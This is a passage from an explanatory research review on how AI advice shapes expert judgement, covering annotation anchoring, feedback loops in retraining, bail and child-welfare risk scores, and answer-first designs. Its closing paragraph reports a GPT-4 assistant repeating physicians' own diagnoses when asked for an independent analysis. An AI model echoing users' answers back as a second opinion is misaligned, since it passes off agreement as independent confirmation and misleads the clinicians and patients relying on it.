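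That correlation exaggerates how far the models share mistakes, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, both are 50 points too low when it lands heads and 50 points too high when it lands tails, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though neither misjudged the coin. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

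Other studies also find that language models resemble one another. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) measured how closely two judges' errors coincide, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they coincide as closely as possible. The average was 0.855 among language models and 0.387 among people. Pooling raised the people's score from 0.55 to 0.611 but the models' only from 0.61 to 0.652. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best combinations of models on Metaculus questions were both accurate and diverse. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less like the others'. Adding a second model can therefore help, but how much depends on the model.

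Evidence from a working platform does not settle whether people have absorbed the models' errors. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards what the three models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the truth, each extra ten points between the community's forecast and a model's was associated with an extra shift towards the model of only 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7). The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The later forecasts also dated from about two months after the launch, when few people can have been using chatbots to forecast, and the models they were compared with did not yet exist.

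Help from a model can also reduce the number of errors people share. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first of two experiments, novices who had AI help during training shared more errors than those who had it while diagnosing. In the second, novices who had used the AI on earlier scans shared fewer errors when they later worked without it.

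Shared errors can become rarer even as errors become more correlated, simply because people make fewer of them. Suppose two doctors are each wrong on 40% of scans, independently, so both are wrong on 16%. If AI help halves each doctor's error rate but half of the remaining errors now coincide, both are wrong on 10%. The correlation between their errors has risen from zero to about 0.4, yet a hospital that relies on the second doctor to catch the first one's mistakes is better off. If the errors had stayed independent, both doctors would have been wrong on only 4%.

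Hiding the model's answer would not make all errors independent either. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten data sets with more than 41,000 human decisions, in tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. They took cases where a person working alone had disagreed with the AI and examined what a second person, also working alone, would have chosen. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, and so made the same mistake in more than half of these cases without having seen the AI's answer.

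### Labels made by correcting a model

Many organisations produce labels by asking people to correct a model's output, which is faster than starting from nothing. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and annotators who see its output correct 60% of its errors. They fix 12 of the 20 errors and accept the other 8. If they leave all the right answers alone, the model agrees with the finished labels in 88 cases. Its measured accuracy is 88%, although its true accuracy is still 80%. In general, for a model with accuracy *a* and annotators who correct a share *c* of its errors,

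measured accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

These labels can also make a better model look worse. Suppose a rival model is right in 90 of the 100 cases, including the 8 where the labels are wrong. Those 8 correct answers count as errors along with its 10 real ones, so it scores 82%, and a hospital that trusted the labels would keep the worse model.

Asking a second annotator to check the same output may not reveal the problem. If both annotators miss the same 8 errors, their labels agree perfectly, and the hospital may take their agreement as proof of quality.

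Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured this effect with parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The parsers were statistical systems that predated large language models. The annotators were five MIT students with two months' training and further months of practice. For each of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, one student wrote an annotation from scratch and a second corrected it. Two others corrected the output of two parsers, Turbo and RBG. The researchers did not tell the students making corrections whether an annotation came from a person or a program.

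This produced three sets of labels. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser got both the grammatical link and its name right, according to each set.

| Source of the labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human annotation | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human labels, but each scored three to four points higher than the other against labels that came from its own output. Turbo's apparent error rate fell from 17.7% to 10.8%, about the same relative change as in the example with 80% and 88%.

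A higher score might mean that the parser had helped the annotators find better answers. To check, the fifth student ranked the competing labels for each sentence without knowing where they came from. The judges preferred the human labels about 62–64% of the time when these differed from the corrected Turbo output. The preference was strongest, at 79–85%, when an annotator had approved an answer that only Turbo gave. It fell to 52–58% when both parsers had given the approved answer. Some of the parsers' extra points therefore probably came from choices between two acceptable analyses, but most of each parser's advantage on its own labels came from mistakes that annotators failed to correct.

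People miss some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had written these "AI" suggestions. Each person checked ten, and the analysis used the last seven, of which four were wrong. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the definition of a valid figure, although the definition was on the screen.

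If annotators missed errors at random, a model trained on their labels might average out much of the damage, but when they consistently miss the same kind of error, the next model learns to repeat it. Experts may also help most with this kind of error, since they are more likely to understand the definitions.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also left more correct figures alone. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a regression that adjusted for other characteristics. The extra work therefore did not make the labels less accurate overall, but it brought them closer to the suggestions, which would raise a model's measured accuracy.

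People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, while a small bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how accurate they would have been without them. A score of 68% is not impressive, because participants who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%.

### Retraining on records the model has influenced

Retraining a model on partly corrected labels can still improve it. In the first example, the annotators' labels are right in 92 of 100 cases, so a new model that reproduced them exactly would be 92% accurate, compared with 80% for the old one. It would also repeat the 8 remaining errors, which independent annotators might have caught. Later rounds of correction will remove few of these errors if they are the kind that annotators tend to overlook.

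Retraining is riskier when the model's predictions affect which outcomes a hospital records. Often the hospital learns the truth only if a doctor acts on a suspicion, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same kind of shadow on a lung scan. Doctors consider their histories and order biopsies for 200, of whom 60 have cancer. Another 24 of the remaining 800 also have cancer. The true rate is 8.4%, but a model trained only on the biopsied patients will estimate 30%. If the hospital counts everyone without a biopsy as healthy, the model will estimate 6%. The hospital cannot tell how wrong either estimate is, because it does not know about the 24 cancers that were not biopsied.

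Once doctors see the model's predictions, underestimates of risk become harder to discover. If the model overestimates the risk for some group, doctors order more biopsies and the negative results expose the mistake. If it underestimates the risk and doctors trust it, they order fewer biopsies and find fewer cancers, so the next model's training data contain little evidence that the estimate was too low. A doctor who sometimes orders a biopsy despite a low prediction supplies that evidence, so her independence helps future patients even if she is wrong about the current one.

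A prediction can also make itself come true. Suppose 60 of 100 intensive care patients with severe brain injuries would die even with full treatment, and a model correctly gives each patient a 60% risk of death. After seeing this prediction, doctors withdraw life support from 50 of the patients, chosen at random, and all 50 die. Of the other 50, 30 die, which brings the total to 80. A new model trained on these records will predict an 80% risk. If the doctors continue as before, 80% of such patients will die and the model will look perfectly calibrated, even though 20 of every 80 deaths result from the decision to stop treatment.

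The opposite happens when a warning leads to successful treatment. This simulation uses invented figures to trace a warning system through two rounds of retraining. Of 1,000 patients on a ward, 200 have a certain abnormal blood result. Without early treatment, 40% of them deteriorate, and early treatment reduces this to 10%. Doctors treat early whenever the model puts the risk above 20%, and otherwise do not.

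| Version of the model | Predicted risk for the 200 | Doctors' response | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, trained before anyone used it | 40% | Treat | 20 |
| Second, trained on the first version's period | 10% | Do not treat | 80 |
| Third, trained on the second version's period | 40% | Treat | 20 |

The second model fits its training data perfectly. It fails because those data describe treated patients, while doctors read its prediction as the risk without treatment.

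The result depends on several strong assumptions. The model does not take treatment into account, each version learns only from the latest period, and doctors have no other reason to treat these patients. If the hospital kept all its old records and every period were equally long, the predicted risk would fall to 25% after one period of treatment and 20% after two, so the failure would come later. The most important assumption here is that doctors always follow the model. If they treated only half of the flagged patients, 25% of the group would deteriorate and the second model would still give a warning. With these figures, the second model fails only if doctors follow more than two-thirds of the warnings. Doctors who follow a good model can therefore make the data misleading for training the next one. This does not justify withholding treatment at random, and a hospital would do better to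 record the treatment and include it in the analysis.

These examples show how retraining can fail, but not how often it fails in real hospitals. The annotation experiments don't show this either, because neither followed a model through retraining. Berzak and colleagues scored existing parsers against the labels, and Beck and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI.

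### Changes in people's own judgement

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used a laboratory task to follow people's judgements into a model and back to other people. Fifty participants saw arrays of twelve faces for half a second each and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" for 53%. They then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new arrays.

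The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. If people call 53% of a set of similar arrays sad, and the classifier cannot distinguish those arrays from the rest, it will match the most answers by calling all of them sad. Glickman and Sharot tested this with artificial labels. When they trained the classifier on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was 3 points. When they used random labels with the same slight excess, it answered "more sad" every time. Reporting a probability of 53% instead of a yes-or-no answer would remove this cause of exaggeration.

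New participants first did the task alone and called 49.9% of the arrays more sad. They then judged 300 more arrays, answering each one before they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers gradually became more biased, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block to 61.4% in the last. Since participants had not yet seen the classifier's answer for the same array, they had picked up its general tendency. In the terms used earlier, *U* had changed as well as *A*.

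Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's showed no such change. The bias grew when participants saw the classifier's answers labelled as another person's, or people's answers labelled as an AI's, but only to about 55% in both conditions. Both the size of the classifier's bias and the belief that it was an AI seem to have contributed.

Participants had some reason to learn from the classifier. It was right on 66% of arrays, compared with 63% for the people who supplied its training data, and participants had little else to learn from. Glickman and Sharot note that adopting an AI's bias can be rational for someone who believes the AI is better than people.

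The same process can make people more accurate. In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. After working with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error on their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After working with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were about equally large relative to their starting points. People may therefore be poor judges of whether a biased system has changed them.

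We can learn little about experts from these experiments. No profession trains people to judge the average mood of twelve faces in half a second, so participants had no established skill to rely on. A radiologist has years of practice and can sometimes check her judgement against a biopsy result. The face experiment also lasted only a few hundred trials, and the researchers did not train a second classifier on the newly biased answers. It therefore covers one pass around the loop, and we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing.

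The evidence from real deployments for a lasting change in experts' own judgement is indirect. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, radiologists rejected fewer of the embolism tool's flags in the second year than at first, but there were no unaided readings to show whether their own judgement had changed. Measuring the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define would test this directly. A study by He and colleagues comes closer to medical practice. Encouragingly, novices who had AI help on earlier scans were later more accurate without it. But they were still learning what a tumour looks like, so the result may not hold for specialists who learned to read scans before they had an AI.

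## Evidence from courts and public services

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody's treatment or freedom depended on the answers. Judges and child-welfare workers, however, have used risk scores in decisions about real people. In a few places, the way officials introduced the score, or a fault in it, has let researchers separate the score's influence from agreement that would have occurred without it.

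### A risk score shown in half of cases

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a *signature bond*, a signed promise to return to court, or to require *cash bail*, a deposit of money. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers ran a randomised trial there of a score called the Public Safety Assessment. The score is a simple weighted formula, not a modern learned model. It uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Another formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

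In the Wisconsin experiment mentioned earlier, the judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains why this amounted to randomisation. Court staff calculated the score for every case and assigned case numbers in order of arrival. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers, so chance effectively decided in which cases the judge saw the score. The judge's printout also listed the criminal history behind the score, so the trial measures the effect of both together.

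The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the person's job, family and time in the area. The score uses none of this, so the judge had many possible sources of private information. Court commissioners hold these hearings, though the published analyses call them judges. They did not have to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

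The table shows how often the judge required cash bail among 1,891 people arrested in the first year of the trial. The counts come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025).

| Recommendation | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
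| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

The judge required bail more often when the score recommended it and less often when it did not. These changes cancelled out, so the last row alone does not show that the judge responded to the score. Agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0.

This influence is larger than it may seem. The judge already agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it, so seeing it could only create agreement in the other 30%. If seeing the recommendation never turned agreement into disagreement, it changed just under a fifth of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. Some of these were probably close calls. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing in which the prosecution asked for $300 and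 the defence for a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the score.

### Whether the decisions improved

To find out whether the score helped, Imai and colleagues sorted people by how they would behave under each decision.

| Type of person | Offends if released? | Offends if detained? | A helpful score should make detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | less likely |
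| Preventable | Yes | No | more likely |
| Risky | Yes | Yes | more or less likely, depending on the costs |

"Offends" here can also mean missing a court date. The method assumes that anyone who would offend if detained would also offend if released. This assumption is less certain for cash bail, because a person who struggles to pay might commit a crime as a result.

Nobody can observe a person's type, since each person receives only one decision. Imai and colleagues therefore estimated the probability of each type from recorded facts such as age and past convictions. To do this, they had to make the awkward assumption that the judge knew nothing else that helped to predict behaviour. They doubted this assumption themselves, but their results were largely the same when they allowed for a moderate amount of hidden information.

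The researchers estimated that 67% of people were safe with respect to missing court and 20% were risky, and found that the score had little overall effect on decisions about any type. There were hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and harsher towards riskier men. The share of women required to pay cash bail was 21% without the score and 16% with it, while for men it was 26% and 28%. The difference between these two changes is only about 1.5 standard errors in the raw counts. Using a statistical model, the researchers found a significant widening of the gender gap for violent crime, but only 109 people in the data committed a violent crime. They found no discernible effect on racial differences.

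Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid the assumption about the judge's knowledge by asking only whether a person would offend on a signature bond. The judge makes a *false negative* by giving a signature bond to someone who then offends, and a *false positive* by requiring bail from someone who would not have offended without it. Because of the selective labels problem, researchers can count only the false negatives.

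Randomising whether the judge sees the score makes it possible to estimate the change in false positives, because the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. If more of these people received signature bonds when the judge saw the score, the judge must have required unnecessary bail from fewer of them.

In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, 22.4% of all defendants in cases without the score received a signature bond and offended, while 52.4% received one and did not. With the score, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. False negatives therefore fell by 1.1 points and false positives by 0.7, a total drop in errors of about 1.7 points. The standard error of this simple estimate is about 3.7 points, so the true error rate could easily have stayed the same or risen.

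Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for defendants' characteristics, and found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. They describe the judge's error rate as unchanged. However, if the score changed only 5.6% of decisions, it could have lowered the error rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. A realistic benefit of one or two points would be very hard to detect with 1,891 cases. The trial gives no evidence that the score helped, but it cannot rule out a modest benefit or harm.

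The comparison with the score alone is less direct because no court followed the recommendations automatically. When the judge required bail and the score recommended a signature bond, nobody knows what the person would have done on that bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst possible results of following the score. The score recommended bail in 36% of cases, far more often than the judge required it, and following it would have led to more unnecessary bail.

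Which system is better depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a missed offence. In a 2024 preprint of the same article, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge alone did better on violent crime if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed offence. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. The data did not clearly favour the score alone at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts as the score. It did not receive the police account or the lawyers' arguments, so the result does not show how a language model would do with all the judge's information.

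Both analyses use only about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarised the final report for the county. By then, the county had been printing the score for every eligible defendant since January 2020, a change announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). After that change, there was no random sample of cases with hidden scores to show whether the judge's reliance on the score later changed.

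### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on models trained on the county's records from 2010 to 2014. The models estimate the risk that a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the predicted risk of placement is high enough, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

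Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had set some of the inputs to zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. Because it changed the displayed score but not the family's circumstances, they could compare calls with the same displayed score but different correct scores. Workers who blindly followed the displayed score would have investigated these calls equally often, whatever their correct scores.

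When the displayed risk score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the calls whose risk it understated, compared with about 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been sensible. After a visit, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, but for only 15% of the others in that range. Workers were less successful at spotting overstated risk, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and still investigated 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

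Workers may have caught these errors because the errors were unusually easy to spot. The correct records were still in the county's data system, and the workers had learned to read them before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that both factors helped, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. A model can also misjudge a family when its inputs are correct, and then there is no wrong entry for a worker to notice.

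It is also unclear how much the displayed score influenced the workers. Among calls whose correct score met the threshold for mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the tool. But after the launch, workers investigated about the same share of these calls whatever score they saw. If the score itself had caused the increase, the rate should have stayed lower when the fault lowered the displayed score. Perhaps workers had learned from the tool which kinds of family to examine more closely, or perhaps something else changed at the same time.

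### Judges after the introduction of a score

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a score for sentencing people convicted of serious crimes in Virginia. The score was not randomly assigned. Ben-Michael and colleagues group the study with others that estimate effects using score thresholds or staggered introductions. Suppose a formula recommends an alternative to prison for anyone with up to 35 points. People with 35 and 36 points are nearly alike, so a jump in sentences between them is probably due to the recommendation. If courts adopt a score at different times, researchers can use the courts still waiting to estimate what would have happened without it.

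An earlier version of the study, a 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac, found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. Over time, judges seemed to use the scores less. The paper found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In a summary for a lecture, Stevenson (2021) added that the prison population did not fall either, although judges had been explicitly told that the score was meant to reduce it.

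A score can also influence decisions differently for different groups of defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that the racial gap in detention grew after a risk score was introduced. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

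### Selective adherence

The pattern in Kentucky could be an example of *selective adherence*, following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Selective adherence may not show up in an overall average. If officials follow a negative prediction for 60% of people from one group and 40% from another, they follow it half the time overall, which looks like moderate reliance. The disparity can arise even if the algorithm treats both groups identically.

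In courts, the two groups of defendants may differ in ways visible to the judge but not to the researcher. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc avoided this problem in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* by inventing the cases. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher.

The first experiment, with 605 participants, did not find that people followed a prediction more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Only this experiment, of the three, found such selective adherence. It found no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice, so this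 bias may have little to do with algorithms.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in the Dutch benefits system had made officials more alert to it. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. The civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, or the second result may have been due to chance.

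Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also report finding no automation bias, but they tested whether people followed an algorithm more than a human expert, which would not have detected people who trusted both too much.

### Private information, prejudice or a different aim

An official who overrides a score may know something relevant, may be prejudiced, or may have an aim that the score does not measure. Stevenson and Doleac think judges in Virginia departed from the recommendations partly for this last reason. A judge might, for example, give a 19-year-old a short sentence because she considers him less to blame, even though she accepts that young people reoffend more often. Child-welfare workers also have to consider how urgent a call is and whether somebody has recently visited the family. If researchers assess such decisions only by how well they predict behaviour, a deliberate choice will look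 like an error.

Outcomes provide some evidence about private information, but they are easy to misread. The Dane County judge made fewer errors about violent crime than the score did, but could have done so merely by requiring bail less often, without knowing more about each person. Only about 6% of defendants committed a violent crime, so a rule that gave everyone a signature bond would probably have made fewer such errors than either the judge or the score.

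Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked at cases in which the score recommended bail. In these cases, an override is correct if the judge imposes a signature bond and the person then behaves well. Showing the judge the score did not significantly change how often this happened, and they conclude that the judge did not necessarily override the score correctly. The comparison tests whether seeing the score improved the overrides, not whether the judge had private information.

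Other researchers compare strict and lenient judges who receive cases roughly at random. Suppose a score recommends bail for 100 people before each of two judges. The strict judge overrides the score and releases 20 people, of whom 2 offend, while the lenient judge releases 40, of whom 12 offend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, 10 of the 20 additional people she released offended, a rate of 50%. Researchers can calculate this rate separately for each racial group. If it were 50% for white defendants and 20% for Black defendants, the additional white defendants she released would have been much riskier, which would be evidence that she held Black defendants to a stricter standard. It would not show whether she did so deliberately.

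Mistaken recommendations provide another test because the mistakes are unrelated to an official's private information about the case. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors sometimes produced the wrong recommendation. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences.

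### Why the laboratory results look different

The judge in Dane County and the call workers in Allegheny County overrode scores much more often than one might expect from experiments on automation bias. Part of the difference arises because laboratory studies often concentrate on cases with wrong advice, while the Dane County figures average over all cases, including the majority in which the judge would have agreed with the score anyway.

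The Dane County score was also a weaker display than a mark on a mammogram, which shows a radiologist where to look. The score came on a sheet of paper, alongside a police account and two lawyers' arguments. The account and arguments gave the judge reasons to disagree with the score that did not depend on checking it. A radiologist who works from the same image as the software has less independent evidence. This may be why radiologists came to reject so few of the embolism tool's flags in the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, although that study also covered real clinical work.

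Accountability may also help. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier findings that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions, and more when they are short of time or the task is complex. The call workers had time to inspect the records. But accountability can encourage deference if officials have to justify only their disagreements. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a case labelled mandatory, but not to investigate one. They still closed about a third of the mandatory cases.

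None of these field studies varied the display, the time available or the rules for overrides, so they can't show which of these mattered most. The officials also had to forecast behaviour that nobody could know in advance, such as whether a person would return to court after a bail hearing, whereas a radiologist can in principle find out whether a tumour is present. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts. Officials may therefore resist a risk score partly because they expect any forecast of human behaviour to be wrong fairly often.

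## Measures meant to keep the expert's judgement independent

The field studies in courts and child-welfare offices could not show what had protected the officials' judgement, because none of them varied the display, the time available or the rules for overriding a score. Other researchers have varied some of these, for example by making experts answer before they see the prediction or by adding warnings or explanations to it. They have also worked out when it would be better not to show the prediction.

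### Answering first

Some systems require experts to record their own answer before they see the AI's prediction. The prediction then can't anchor that answer, and the experts have to look at the case themselves. Researchers class this requirement as a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think when they decide. Checklists and compulsory pauses are older examples from medicine.

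Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The forcing functions made participants answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or press a button to get it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient.

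| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing improved accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on them. It made almost no difference to overall accuracy, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to about 67% judging by the figures. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out because a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong. If people behaved the same way with a model that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower their overall accuracy by almost four percentage points.

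The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works best. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to prefer and trust a system more when they did worse on its wrong suggestions. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes one researcher's view that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate this friction more willingly than consumers would. But their willingness wouldn't ensure that the designs reduce bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric violence risk, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

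In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested having professionals answer before seeing the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI, an average of eight image classifiers, flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start. The other eight saw them only after recording their own answers, which they could then change.

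Radiologists who saw the flags at once reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. The second group revised only 70 of its 10,560 answers. In 47 of these revisions the radiologists accepted a flag, about 4% of the flags they saw, so they must have reported roughly 61% of the flagged findings unaided. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the flags raised agreement by about ten points when shown at once, but only four when shown after an initial answer. But the groups were small, and the difference between 71% and 65% was significant only by the study's lenient standard.

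Answering first did not make these radiologists more accurate. Their accuracy was 90%, against 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. On the findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, those who answered first did better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and worse when it was right (94% against 96%). After revising their answers, they still disagreed with the AI on 11% of all findings, and the accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of these disagreements. Their first answers also seem to have anchored them. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not measurably slow them down.

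### A system that gets worse

In these experiments, the AI's quality stayed constant. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a reliable system begins to fail. Its 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers set the AI's advice by hand and told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing.

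The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The advice was right for nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants answered before they saw the advice and could then revise their answer, while the others saw the advice before they heard the recording.

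Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected answering first to help participants resist the bad advice. The gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, and the groups did not differ overall, so the trial provides weak evidence that answering first did harm and no evidence that it helped.

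The first answers did not become significantly less accurate from block to block. Harder recordings in later blocks, tiredness or the mismatched pictures are therefore unlikely to have caused the decline, since any of these should have affected the first answers too. So participants had often written down the right answer before changing it to the system's wrong one.

At first, it was usually reasonable for participants to defer to the system, because they had read that it was 96% accurate. Their mistake was not noticing that the system had changed. Only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability unprompted, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, so they seem to have blamed themselves for the growing disagreement.

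It would have been hard for the participants to know better. Nothing in the procedure told them which answers were right, they had no other information about the patient's condition, and the decline took only 40 recordings. A hospital system might fail more gradually, which would be harder to notice, or its users might learn of mistakes from later tests.

### What a recorded first answer preserves

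Even so, the first answers contained evidence of the failure. Suppose the participants were right on 75% of recordings unaided and their errors were independent of the system's. If the system was 90% accurate, their first answers would agree with it on 70% of recordings (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the system became wrong every time, agreement would fall to 25%. Anyone comparing the two sets of answers could detect this drop without knowing the correct diagnoses. The final answers would provide weaker evidence, because in the trial's last block, participants who had answered first still agreed with the system on 48% of recordings after seeing its advice.

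An expert's first answer, recorded before she sees the model's prediction, can be useful even when it doesn't improve the final decision. Software can combine it with the prediction without counting the prediction twice, and a hospital can use it to score or retrain the model. The hospital has to store it separately, because the expert's extra work is lost if her final answer overwrites it.

Having experts answer before they see the AI's answer protects only their judgement of that case. Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered before they saw the classifier's response, and their first answers still drifted towards its bias. Experts who know that the AI's answer is coming might also start to enter hasty first answers, and none of these trials lasted long enough to show whether they would. A hospital could check by telling experts, before some randomly chosen cases, that their first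 answer will be final. If experts take less care when they expect the AI's answer, their first answers in the other cases should be less accurate or quicker.

If experts answer first and then share their answers with a language model, they can bias its analysis instead. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently and then compare its analysis with the physician's. Some physicians saw the model's analysis first, while others made their own diagnosis and then pasted the case and their answers into the system.

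The answers that physicians pasted in influenced the model's own diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the model had received the physician's answers. When it had not, its list contained all three diagnoses from a physician who had worked on the same case only 3% of the time. A physician who saw her own diagnoses repeated as a second opinion could easily have taken them for confirmation. An instruction to ignore the physician's answer evidently did not work, so the software should send the case to the model before it sends the answer.

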